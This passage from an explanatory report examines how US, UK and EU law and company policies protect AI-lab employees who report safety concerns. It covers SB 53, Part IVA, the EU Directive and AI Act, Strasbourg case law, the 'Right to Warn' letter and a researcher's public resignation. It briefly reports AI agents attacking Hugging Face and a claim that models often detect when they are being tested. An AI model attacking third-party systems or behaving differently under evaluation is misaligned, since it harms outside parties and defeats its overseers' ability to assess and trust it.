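The draft could also weaken employees' existing protections. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A developer might argue that the override covers SB 53's whistleblower terms, while an employee could answer that those terms regulate employment rather than AI development. General statutes such as sections 1102.5 and 740 would be more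 likely to remain in force.

Section 1102.5 might remain in force but lose much of its value to AI employees if a federal law suspended SB 53's duties to report incidents and follow a safety framework. A company that ignored those duties would no longer be violating state law, so its employees would have fewer violations to report. New York's section 740 would lose less of its value, because it also protects reports of dangers that break no law. For now the draft has no legal force, so the state statutes still apply.

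## British and European whistleblower statutes and AI

Few American states protect employees who report dangers that involve no breach of law, but Britain has done so in every industry since July 1999. EU law is narrower because it mostly protects reports of breaches of EU law. But it covers more kinds of people than SB 53 or the British statute, and expressly gives them immunity from lawsuits. Since 2 August 2026, it has also protected reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

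### What a British worker may report

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it emerged after a series of scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s that staff had often known of serious problems but feared the consequences of speaking out. Parliament responded with the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added Part IVA to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996).

Under section 43B, a disclosure of information qualifies for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of these:

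- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of the above.

The harm may lie in the past, the present or the future, although a future harm has to be "likely".

Danger to health or safety matters most for AI. An employee can report it even if nobody has broken a law and only one person is in danger, whereas SB 53 covers only dangers that amount to a catastrophic risk. The researcher in example A could report that a model able to help make a biological weapon would endanger people if the company released it or someone stole it. The researcher would still need reasonable grounds for believing that people are likely to be endangered.

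An employee who reasonably believes that criminals are likely to use a new model for cyberattacks could report a likely criminal offence, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal has held that the offender does not have to be the employer. This applies even to attacks that only empty bank accounts and might not endanger anyone's health. SB 53's list of dangers leaves out attacks that a person directs.

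The legal obligation can also arise under foreign law, since section 43B applies wherever the failure occurs and whichever country's law governs it. If the engineer in example B worked in London for a Californian developer, the missed deadline under SB 53 would count. The skipped tests in example C would also count if the developer was large enough that SB 53 required it to follow its own safety framework.

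Parliament added the public-interest requirement in 2013, after tribunals had let workers use the statute for complaints about their own employment contracts. According to the UK government's factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the wrongdoing will generally affect people other than the worker, and a tribunal may also consider its nature, its impact and who was responsible. A warning about a dangerous model should easily meet the requirement, but a complaint about an engineer's bonus formula probably would not.

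A worker no longer loses protection because of a bad motive, but a tribunal may cut the award by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith, for instance out of a grudge (MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*). The American judge in *Saini* took motive more seriously.

A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it. This could matter to staff on defence contracts, because anyone who reveals classified information in breach of the Official Secrets Act cannot rely on Part IVA.

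### Who counts as a worker

Part IVA covers employees in any role, so the marketing colleague who sees the test result in example A has the same protection as the researcher who produced it. It also covers agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. People can also claim for retaliation that happens after they leave.

The main gap in coverage is people who are genuinely in business for themselves. An outside tester supplied to a lab by an agency would probably count as a worker. A consultant who evaluates models for a dozen clients and sets the terms of the work probably would not, and a testing company could not claim if a lab cancelled its contract. Most private-sector job applicants also fall outside the statute, even if they learn something alarming at an interview.

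### Whether the company can still sue

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes a term in an agreement between a worker and their employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if it qualifies under section 43B and the worker makes it to a recipient the Act allows, under the conditions the Act sets. Section 43J applies to settlements as well as employment contracts, so an employer cannot use a severance payment to buy a worker's silence about anything the worker could reveal in a protected disclosure.

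The fullest recent discussion is in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025). Rogerson had worked at Werner Erhard's London home under a confidentiality agreement with a charity registered in Singapore. After resigning in 2019, he alleged that Erhard had regularly abused staff verbally and physically. Erhard's side denies this, and the charity says that Rogerson was after money. In 2021 the charity began arbitration against him in Singapore for breach of the agreement, claiming £50,000 and an order to stop him contacting its past and present staff.

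Rogerson argued before an employment tribunal that the arbitration was retaliation. The charity replied that people who bring legal proceedings are immune from being sued for it. An appeal tribunal agreed with the charity, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in December 2025. The charity had accepted that threatening to sue a whistleblower could be unlawful retaliation, and Lady Justice Andrews saw no rational reason to protect a worker from the threat but not from the lawsuit. She said a disclosure that leaves a worker open to such claims "cannot be described as 'protected' in any meaningful sense". She held that the immunity covers what people say in litigation, not the decision to start it.

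Andrews also thought that section 43J prevents an employer from forbidding a protected disclosure in advance and from winning damages for one afterwards. English courts would refuse to enforce a Singapore award that ignored this, even though Singapore law governed the agreement. The rest of a confidentiality agreement remains valid, so the employer could still use it to protect other trade secrets. All of this assumed that Rogerson's disclosures were protected, which the employment tribunal has yet to decide.

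A protected disclosure therefore defeats a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The outcome is less clear for a claim based only on the equitable duty of confidence, as in the moped case, because section 43J covers only agreements and Part IVA contains no general immunity. A company could therefore sue on the equitable duty alone. It would probably still lose, because a judge weighing the public interest would find it hard to condemn a disclosure that Parliament has chosen to protect. The worker could also claim compensation for being sued, on the reasoning in *Rogerson*.

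The statute gives workers less protection for how they obtain evidence. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled against a technology teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, because the school had disciplined him for the break-in and not for reporting the weakness. An AI engineer who bypasses an access control to prove that a lab's security is poor could lose for the same reason.

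### What a British worker can win

An employee's dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it. The employee can claim from the first day in the job, and compensation has no upper limit (Pienaar, *Sexual Harassment Reports Are Now Protected Disclosures*). At companies that pay in shares, a capped award might cover only a small part of what a dismissed researcher loses.

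For harm short of dismissal, such as a demotion, the disclosure only needs to have had more than a trivial influence on the employer. For dismissal, it must have been the main reason, a stricter test that favours companies. Under California's SB 53, the report need only be a contributing factor. If a company dismissed an engineer partly over a report but mainly over an unrelated quarrel, the engineer could win in California but would lose in London.

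A dismissed employee also has seven days to ask the tribunal to keep the contract running until the full hearing. The tribunal will do so only if the claim looks likely to succeed, and few people can assemble a persuasive case in a week. Claims can also fail because of later missed deadlines, as Rogerson's claim against Erhard personally did. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if the employee wins.

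The Employment Rights Act 2025 did little for someone with a safety concern. Its main change to section 43B was to add sexual harassment to the list from 6 April 2026. It will also void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. That rule is expected in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

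The changes to ordinary unfair-dismissal claims may matter more. The law firm Travers Smith expects the limit on compensation to end in January 2027, and employees will then need six months' service to claim instead of two years (Hill Dickinson's *Employment Rights Act 2025 tracker*). An engineer who cannot prove that a disclosure was the main reason for a dismissal could then argue that the company had no fair reason for it, and still recover the full loss.

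Britain has no AI statute like SB 53, and the government had not introduced a bill to create one by early December 2026. It is unconfirmed whether any 2026 bill would change Part IVA further. Because British law does not place specific AI duties on developers, an employee there has fewer breaches to report than one in California and has to rely more on reporting the danger itself.

### What EU law protects

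The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, nuclear safety, privacy and the security of computer networks.

Under the Directive, a "breach" includes both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them. An employee might therefore be able to report a developer that arranged its training runs solely to stay below a legal threshold. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment and breaches that are very likely to happen.

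The Directive has no general category for danger, so it does not itself protect a researcher who reports a serious risk that no EU rule addresses, as in example D.

Member states may go further, and France and Ireland have. French law protects people who report a threat to the general interest if they act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report. A researcher in Paris with the test result in example A could rely on that law even if the company had broken no rule. Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, protects reports of danger to any individual's health or safety. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) also voids any term that would "prohibit or restrict" a protected disclosure.

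### Contractors, spouses and testing firms

The Directive protects some of the people LawAI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which would help a couple who both work at the same lab. It extends to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, so if a lab ended its contract with an outside testing firm because one of the firm's testers reported a breach, the firm could have a claim.

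The Directive protects people only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the Directive covers it. An engineer who makes an understandable mistake about the scope of EU law therefore keeps the protection, which is valuable because the AI Act is so complicated.

### The European immunity

Someone who makes a report in line with the Directive "shall not incur liability of any kind", provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If the company sues for breach of secrecy, copyright infringement, defamation or disclosure of trade secrets, they can use this immunity to have the claim dismissed. Unlike section 43J, the immunity applies whether or not the duty of confidence came from a contract.

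The Directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for obtaining the information, unless they committed a separate crime by doing so. An engineer who opened a file against company policy would probably be protected, but one who hacked into a colleague's account probably would not. The British teacher might have had a better argument under this rule, although unauthorised access to a computer is often a crime.

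The Directive gives no immunity for disclosing material that is not needed to reveal the breach. It also does not change the rules on classified information or on lawyer-client confidentiality, which could matter if a company's lawyers supervised the investigation of an incident.

An employee who alleges retaliation must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The law then presumes that the report caused the harm, and the company must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Member states must ensure full compensation and penalise companies that retaliate or bring vexatious lawsuits, as well as people who knowingly report false information. An employee cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing in advance to arbitrate disputes.

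### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission had warned that the Directive would not automatically protect people who reported such infringements before that date. Some could already rely on the Directive if their reports fell within other fields it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

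The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change this date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 77 and Article 95 but nothing between them, so Article 87 is unchanged. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. An employee who reports now that a system fails to meet those rules may therefore be reporting something that is not yet a breach.

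Duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models were not postponed. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The engineer in example B and the employee in example C would therefore each have a good argument that they were reporting an infringement. The model's age can matter, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

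Example A is harder because the AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the EU market, and this one is internal. The company could argue that building a dangerous model and keeping it in the laboratory does not break the Act. The researcher might answer that the internal model is a version of one already on sale, or that the company is very likely to release it without adequate safeguards. If those beliefs were reasonable, the researcher could be protected even if the company turned out to be right about the law.

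How far back the protection goes is also uncertain. The Commission said it would cover only "reports concerning infringements of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 onwards", as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The date could be that of the report or that of the infringement. Someone who reports in December 2026 that a company skipped a required evaluation in May would argue for the first reading, and could add that the failure continues until the company does the evaluation.

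### The code of practice

Many developers have also signed a voluntary code that helps them show compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with retaliation.

That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". Its examples of what might indicate one include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation here includes dismissal, legal action and bad performance reviews.

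The code is broader than the Directive in one respect, because the information must concern a systemic risk but need not concern a breach of the law. Even the researcher in example D might qualify. But the code lists non-retaliation as an example of good practice and joins it to the other examples with "and/or", so a company could retaliate once and still claim that its culture was healthy overall. A dismissed employee could cite the code in a claim under national law but could not sue on the code alone. The code would be stronger if it made non-retaliation a commitment.

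The code is more exact about incidents. Signatories should send a first report within two days if a model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen model weights, and ten days for a death. An employee who knows that a signatory missed one of these deadlines has useful evidence of undue delay, though missing a deadline in a voluntary code does not automatically infringe the Act.

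### Working for an American company in London or Paris

Someone who ordinarily works in London can use Part IVA regardless of their employer's nationality or the law chosen in their contract. Rogerson's agreement was with a foreign charity, was governed by foreign law and provided for foreign arbitration. People who work abroad have to show a sufficient connection with Britain. In *British Council v Jeffery*, discussed in Littleton Chambers (2020), the Court of Appeal allowed a claim by a British Council employee who worked in Bangladesh, partly because he had an English contract and a British public-sector pension. A researcher who moves permanently from London to the San Francisco office would usually find a sufficient connection much harder to show.

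An employee who habitually works in Paris can rely on French law even if their contract chooses Californian law, because EU rules on contracts don't let that choice deprive employees of the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work. The breach could have taken place in California, since the AI Act also applies to American companies that put their models on the EU market.

Section 43J voids only agreements between a worker and their employer, but American companies often employ their London staff through a British subsidiary while the parent company grants the shares. If the parent puts a promise of silence in the share agreement, it could argue that the section does not apply. The worker might reply that the parent was acting for the subsidiary or was in practice also the employer. The Directive is clearer because it says the employee's rights cannot be limited by "any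 agreement".

A British or French ruling also has limited effect abroad. Under *Rogerson*, an English court would not enforce a foreign award against someone for making a protected disclosure, but a court in the United States might, and many employees of American companies hold their shares there.

A researcher who works in San Francisco and reports a breach of the AI Act to the EU authorities is less protected. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of violations of state, federal and local law, not European law. The Directive does not specify how a European court could undo a dismissal in California. Under at-will employment, the company could fire the researcher unless the same conduct also broke an American law or posed a danger that SB 53 covers.

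## For and against a right to warn the public

American, British and European whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports to a manager or an official. An employee who tells a newspaper the same thing usually has to meet extra conditions or has no protection. Some people in the AI industry object that officials may be unable or unwilling to act, and that people have a right to know about dangers they face. Others think that staff who publish what they know could create new dangers.

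### OpenAI's exit agreements

The demand for a right to warn grew out of how OpenAI treated people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo worked there on governance and safety, mainly forecasting, for two years before announcing his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that he believed he had lost vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

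Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Besides promising never to criticise OpenAI, people who signed agreed not to do anything that might harm its finances or reputation. They could not mention that the agreement existed, which is probably why hardly anyone outside the company knew about it. More than 500 people may have signed.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that nobody would lose vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause that let the company take that equity back, although Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the clause. OpenAI dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit agreement and released most former staff from it.

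Kokotajlo could now criticise OpenAI without losing his shares, but he still owed it a duty of confidence. He had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined and described himself as "still not completely free to speak". He could call the company reckless, but using an internal document to prove it might break the agreement.

### What the letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, endorsed it.

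The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

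They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and do not take away vested equity because of such criticism.
- Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise these concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
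- Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Only the last principle would let anyone disclose confidential information. The signatories accepted that employees should not do so unnecessarily, and should first try an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. Until a company had such a process, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

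Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, compared the right to warn to having fire alarms in schools. The comparison suits a general warning better than a leaked document, because a leak can't be undone the way a false alarm can.

The letter contained few specifics, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked on how thin the charges felt. The article suggested that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. Warning the public lawfully is difficult because the details that would make a warning convincing are often confidential.

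OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Daniel Ziegler, a signatory, answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

Supporters of public warnings have since found more evidence for this complaint. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch runs AIWI and is hardly neutral, but if a company tells the public about an incident only when somebody else is about to, employees have a fairly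 good reason to doubt that it will volunteer a bad test result.

### Support from the European Court of Human Rights

The letter asked companies for voluntary promises. In Europe, employees can also rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Convention binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, but not the United States or Australia. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 10 to several employees who disclosed confidential information outside their workplace.

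Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General. In 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that the deputy speaker of parliament had put pressure on prosecutors over a case against four police officers. His office dismissed him. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008) the Strasbourg court ruled that Moldova had violated Article 10. It considered:

- whether the employee had another effective way to report the problem;
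- how much the public interest favoured disclosure;
- whether the information was authentic;
- how much harm the disclosure did;
- the employee's motive;
- how severe the punishment was.

The court said that an employee should normally report first to a superior or a competent authority, and go to the public only "as a last resort". Guja had no obvious place to report, because neither Moldovan law nor his office's rules provided for such reports. Moldova gave him his job back after the judgment but soon dismissed him again, and he won a second case in Strasbourg in 2018.

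*Heinisch v Germany* (2011) extended this protection to someone dismissed by a company. Brigitte Heinisch was a nurse for the elderly at Vivantes, a healthcare company mostly owned by the state of Berlin. After she and her colleagues had repeatedly complained to managers that they were short of staff, she filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of taking money for care it did not provide. Prosecutors dropped the case and Vivantes dismissed her. The Strasbourg court held that the German courts should have protected her, because her allegations had some factual basis and her dismissal could frighten other care workers into silence. A state can therefore violate Article 10 by letting a company fire a whistleblower. But the court expects employees to check their facts as far as they can, and in *Gawlik v Liechtenstein* (2021) a doctor lost partly because he had not checked his.

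The case most useful to AI employees is *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC and gave a journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. The documents helped show how companies were cutting their tax bills, apparently within the law. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European Court of Human Rights first upheld the fine by five votes to two, but its Grand Chamber then ruled for Halet by twelve to five.

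The Grand Chamber said the public interest can cover illegal conduct, conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and information that starts a debate about whether something harms the public. Illegal conduct weighs most in the employee's favour, and information that starts a debate weighs least. The judges also accepted that an employee may sometimes go straight to the media if the problem is the employer's normal, lawful business. Managers already know about that business, and a regulator may have no rule to enforce against it.

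This is close to what the letter's signatories asked for. The employee in example C, whose company skipped tests it had promised the public, could call that reprehensible even if it broke no law. The researcher in example D has only information that might start a debate. Example A is difficult because of the harm disclosure might cause. Halet's documents embarrassed PwC and its clients, whereas a report on how a model helps someone make a biological weapon might be useful to a terrorist.

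Claims under Article 10 are also slow. Halet approached the journalist in 2012 and won more than ten years later. The Strasbourg court can award compensation, but it does not itself give people their jobs back. British and EU judges, who hear a dispute much earlier, should take its decisions into account, but an employee in San Francisco cannot rely on them.

### The case for approved channels

People who want disclosures to stay in approved channels can accept nearly all of the letter's claims about how little outsiders know. They object to publication because it also informs rival companies, foreign governments and would-be attackers. A regulator can check a dangerous test result and question the company while keeping the result secret.

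OpenAI relies partly on this argument. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a statement on its *Raising Concerns Policy* that distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. The company says it prohibits revealing trade secrets because of its technology's "implications for U.S. national security", though it recognises the legal right to make protected disclosures. OpenAI also has a commercial motive for making this argument. Still, a leaked training plan would presumably be useful to a government trying to copy an American model, whatever the leaker's motive.

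Safety information can also be dangerous to disclose. A report that explains why a safeguard failed may show an attacker how to get past it, and a complaint about poor security may reveal to a thief where the company keeps its model weights. The letter's signatories addressed this concern by accepting that employees should protect trade secrets and avoid unnecessary disclosures. Defenders of approved channels may reply that an anxious employee would struggle to judge which details are harmless, particularly if they come from another team's work.

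Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company privately and allows it time, often ninety days, to fix the flaw before publishing. Opponents of a right to warn the public could cite this practice because it keeps dangerous details private while they are most useful to attackers. But it works partly because the company knows the flaw will be made public, so supporters could argue that an AI company has less reason to fix a safety problem quickly if its employees can never disclose it.

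A right to warn could also weaken companies' trust in their safety staff, who need to see unreleased models, failed tests and security reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article sympathetic to whistleblowers, accepts that executives "rightly fear" making their companies unmanageable or letting staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A company might respond by leaving the safety team out of difficult meetings, which would give the team less to leak but also make it worse at preventing accidents.

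Those who favour public warnings can answer that trust has to be mutual. An employee keeps quiet about a danger on the understanding that the company will deal with it, and the right to publish proposed in the letter would apply only after that has failed. Few people seem likely to use the right lightly. *Transformer*'s writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the media or legislators.

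OpenAI's policy calls discussion of safety concerns a "high context endeavor", so colleagues who know the model may understand a worrying result better than an outsider would. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, the policy suggests, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

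That advice is reasonable for most disagreements at work. Someone who thinks a model could kill thousands of people will probably find it inadequate, because a careful group can still make a terrible decision. The people at risk also had no part in the debate. The two sides may disagree most deeply about whether a private company should be making such decisions at all, and improving a hotline would not settle that.

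### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's policy covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can raise a safety concern with colleagues, with the compliance team or through the anonymous hotline. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken law. The policy's examples include gaps in testing and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". They may also report to outside authorities, including the California Attorney General and Congress, without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith, which the policy defines as having a reasonable belief.

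The researcher in example A could therefore tell the compliance team or the Attorney General about the test result without breaking the policy. Telling a journalist would break it, because the policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct. Unlike the American text, an appendix for staff in the EU states that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report.

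The policy also treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to find out whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The employee who raised the concern could end up learning only that the right people had already decided to go ahead.

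Anthropic has published a narrower policy. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that describes how Anthropic will manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies it had not published by December 2025. Example C fits the published policy well, but Example D may not, because an employee can expect the next model to be dangerous without suspecting that the company has broken its own rules.

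In July 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise it. He said Anthropic had begun removing these promises in June and would not enforce the existing ones. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic ten out of ten for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got zero because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection.

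These promises may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that most American employees work at will, and that a company's policy does not normally give them legal rights unless it says so. A company and its staff can also disagree about what the policy allows, as happened in autumn 2026 when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers deny the allegation. Employees are safer relying on a statute where one applies.

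### Jacob Coxon's warning

The most widely read warning from an AI employee so far seems to have revealed no secrets. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

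The press called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it might, because he thought companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) says Coxon argues that the companies' safety work is real but inadequate, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Neither article mentions a confidential document, test result or plan.

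On those facts, Coxon probably did not breach a duty of confidence. His fear was an opinion, and AI executives had already discussed the risk of extinction in public. He also told Mills that models often detect when someone is testing them, but AI companies publish similar findings about their own models. An ordinary confidentiality agreement should not have silenced him, though a promise not to criticise the company could have, which is why the letter's signatories wanted to abolish such promises. If he had published an internal test result to support his fears, he would have needed one of the legal defences available to the researcher in example A.

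The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a harder case. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is his opinion, but the lack of a plan is a fact about the company's work, which a contract as broad as xAI's might cover if the company had never disclosed it publicly. Stanciuc describes the reply as "not a leak", and a company that lets a research leader post such things under his own name would struggle to argue that they are secret.

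An employee who voices only an opinion may also fall outside the whistleblower statutes. The British statute, for instance, protects disclosures of information, so a general prediction with no facts behind it may not qualify. A current employee could therefore publish a fear without breaching any confidence and still lose their job. Coxon avoided this by resigning first, though he gave up his unvested shares.

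Coxon's warning had a considerable effect. According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, though the Republican leaders of the House did not seem to consider the matter urgent. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Defenders of approved channels can fairly say that Coxon had this effect without publishing a secret.

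Supporters of a wider right can point to what Coxon failed to achieve. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A test result might have been harder to dismiss than a prediction. In October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). The proposal would not reward a warning like Coxon's, because he had not accused Anthropic of a violation.

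### How well the channels work

Employees have much less need to go public if internal and official channels work. The evidence on whether these channels work is mixed, and little of it comes from AI companies.

Some good evidence supports internal reporting. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that staff of American companies made through one hotline provider. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. The reports may not have caused this, since well-run companies could be better at both obeying the law and getting staff to speak up. The study did not measure what happened to the people who reported.

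*Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, examined 1,000 calls to the charity's British advice line. About three-quarters of the callers said that nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 15% said their employer had dismissed them. The figures for all workers who speak up are probably much better, because people rarely call an advice line about a concern that their manager has already fixed.

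AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Employees who use the company's own channel can therefore still face retaliation. The figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most employees report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if it were no riskier.

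There is less evidence about AI companies. AIWI says that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies, though employees with complaints may be more likely than others to talk to a campaign group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave all eight companies it scored zero on whether employees can appeal against the result of an investigation, and zero on whether the company measures how well its system works. After the scores came out, Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, but OpenAI's revised policy still provides no appeal.

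Whistleblowers who bring retaliation claims usually lose. Roughly 12% of whistleblowing claims succeeded in the several hundred British employment tribunal judgments from 2015 to 2018 that University of Greenwich researchers read. In the United States, Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, studied the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. Labor Department investigators found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%. Employees who went on to a hearing before an administrative judge won 6 of 93 cases.

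Those numbers probably make the law look worse than it is. Companies often settle strong claims before a ruling, and some of the employees who lost may have had weak cases. The American figures are also about twenty years old, and Congress gave employees more time to file complaints in 2010. None of the decisions was about AI, and there are too few cases under SB 53 to say whether its more generous rules on proof will help. Even so, a retaliation claim is not reliable protection for an AI researcher.

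Winning compensation is also different from getting an agency to act on a warning. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people. Two people sent more than half of the tips, and many others were presumably worthless, so the ratio is a poor measure of how the agency treats a serious one. An AI lab employee would need to know how often and how quickly a regulator investigates a credible report of a dangerous model, and there are not yet enough cases to work that out.

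In Europe this evidence could affect whether a public warning is lawful, because the Strasbourg court asks whether the employee had an effective alternative. An engineer whose company had ignored five earlier reports would have a better argument for going to the press than one whose company usually fixed what staff reported. Koch has urged companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Good figures would help a company that wants to keep safety concerns out of the newspapers. OpenAI had not agreed to publish them by December 2025, according to *Transformer*.

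## Dangers that break no law

Even when a regulator is responsive, the law limits what an employee may report to it. Employees can usually report a serious crime by the company. The regimes differ on whether they can report conduct that is dangerous but lawful, such as building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and telling nobody about it.
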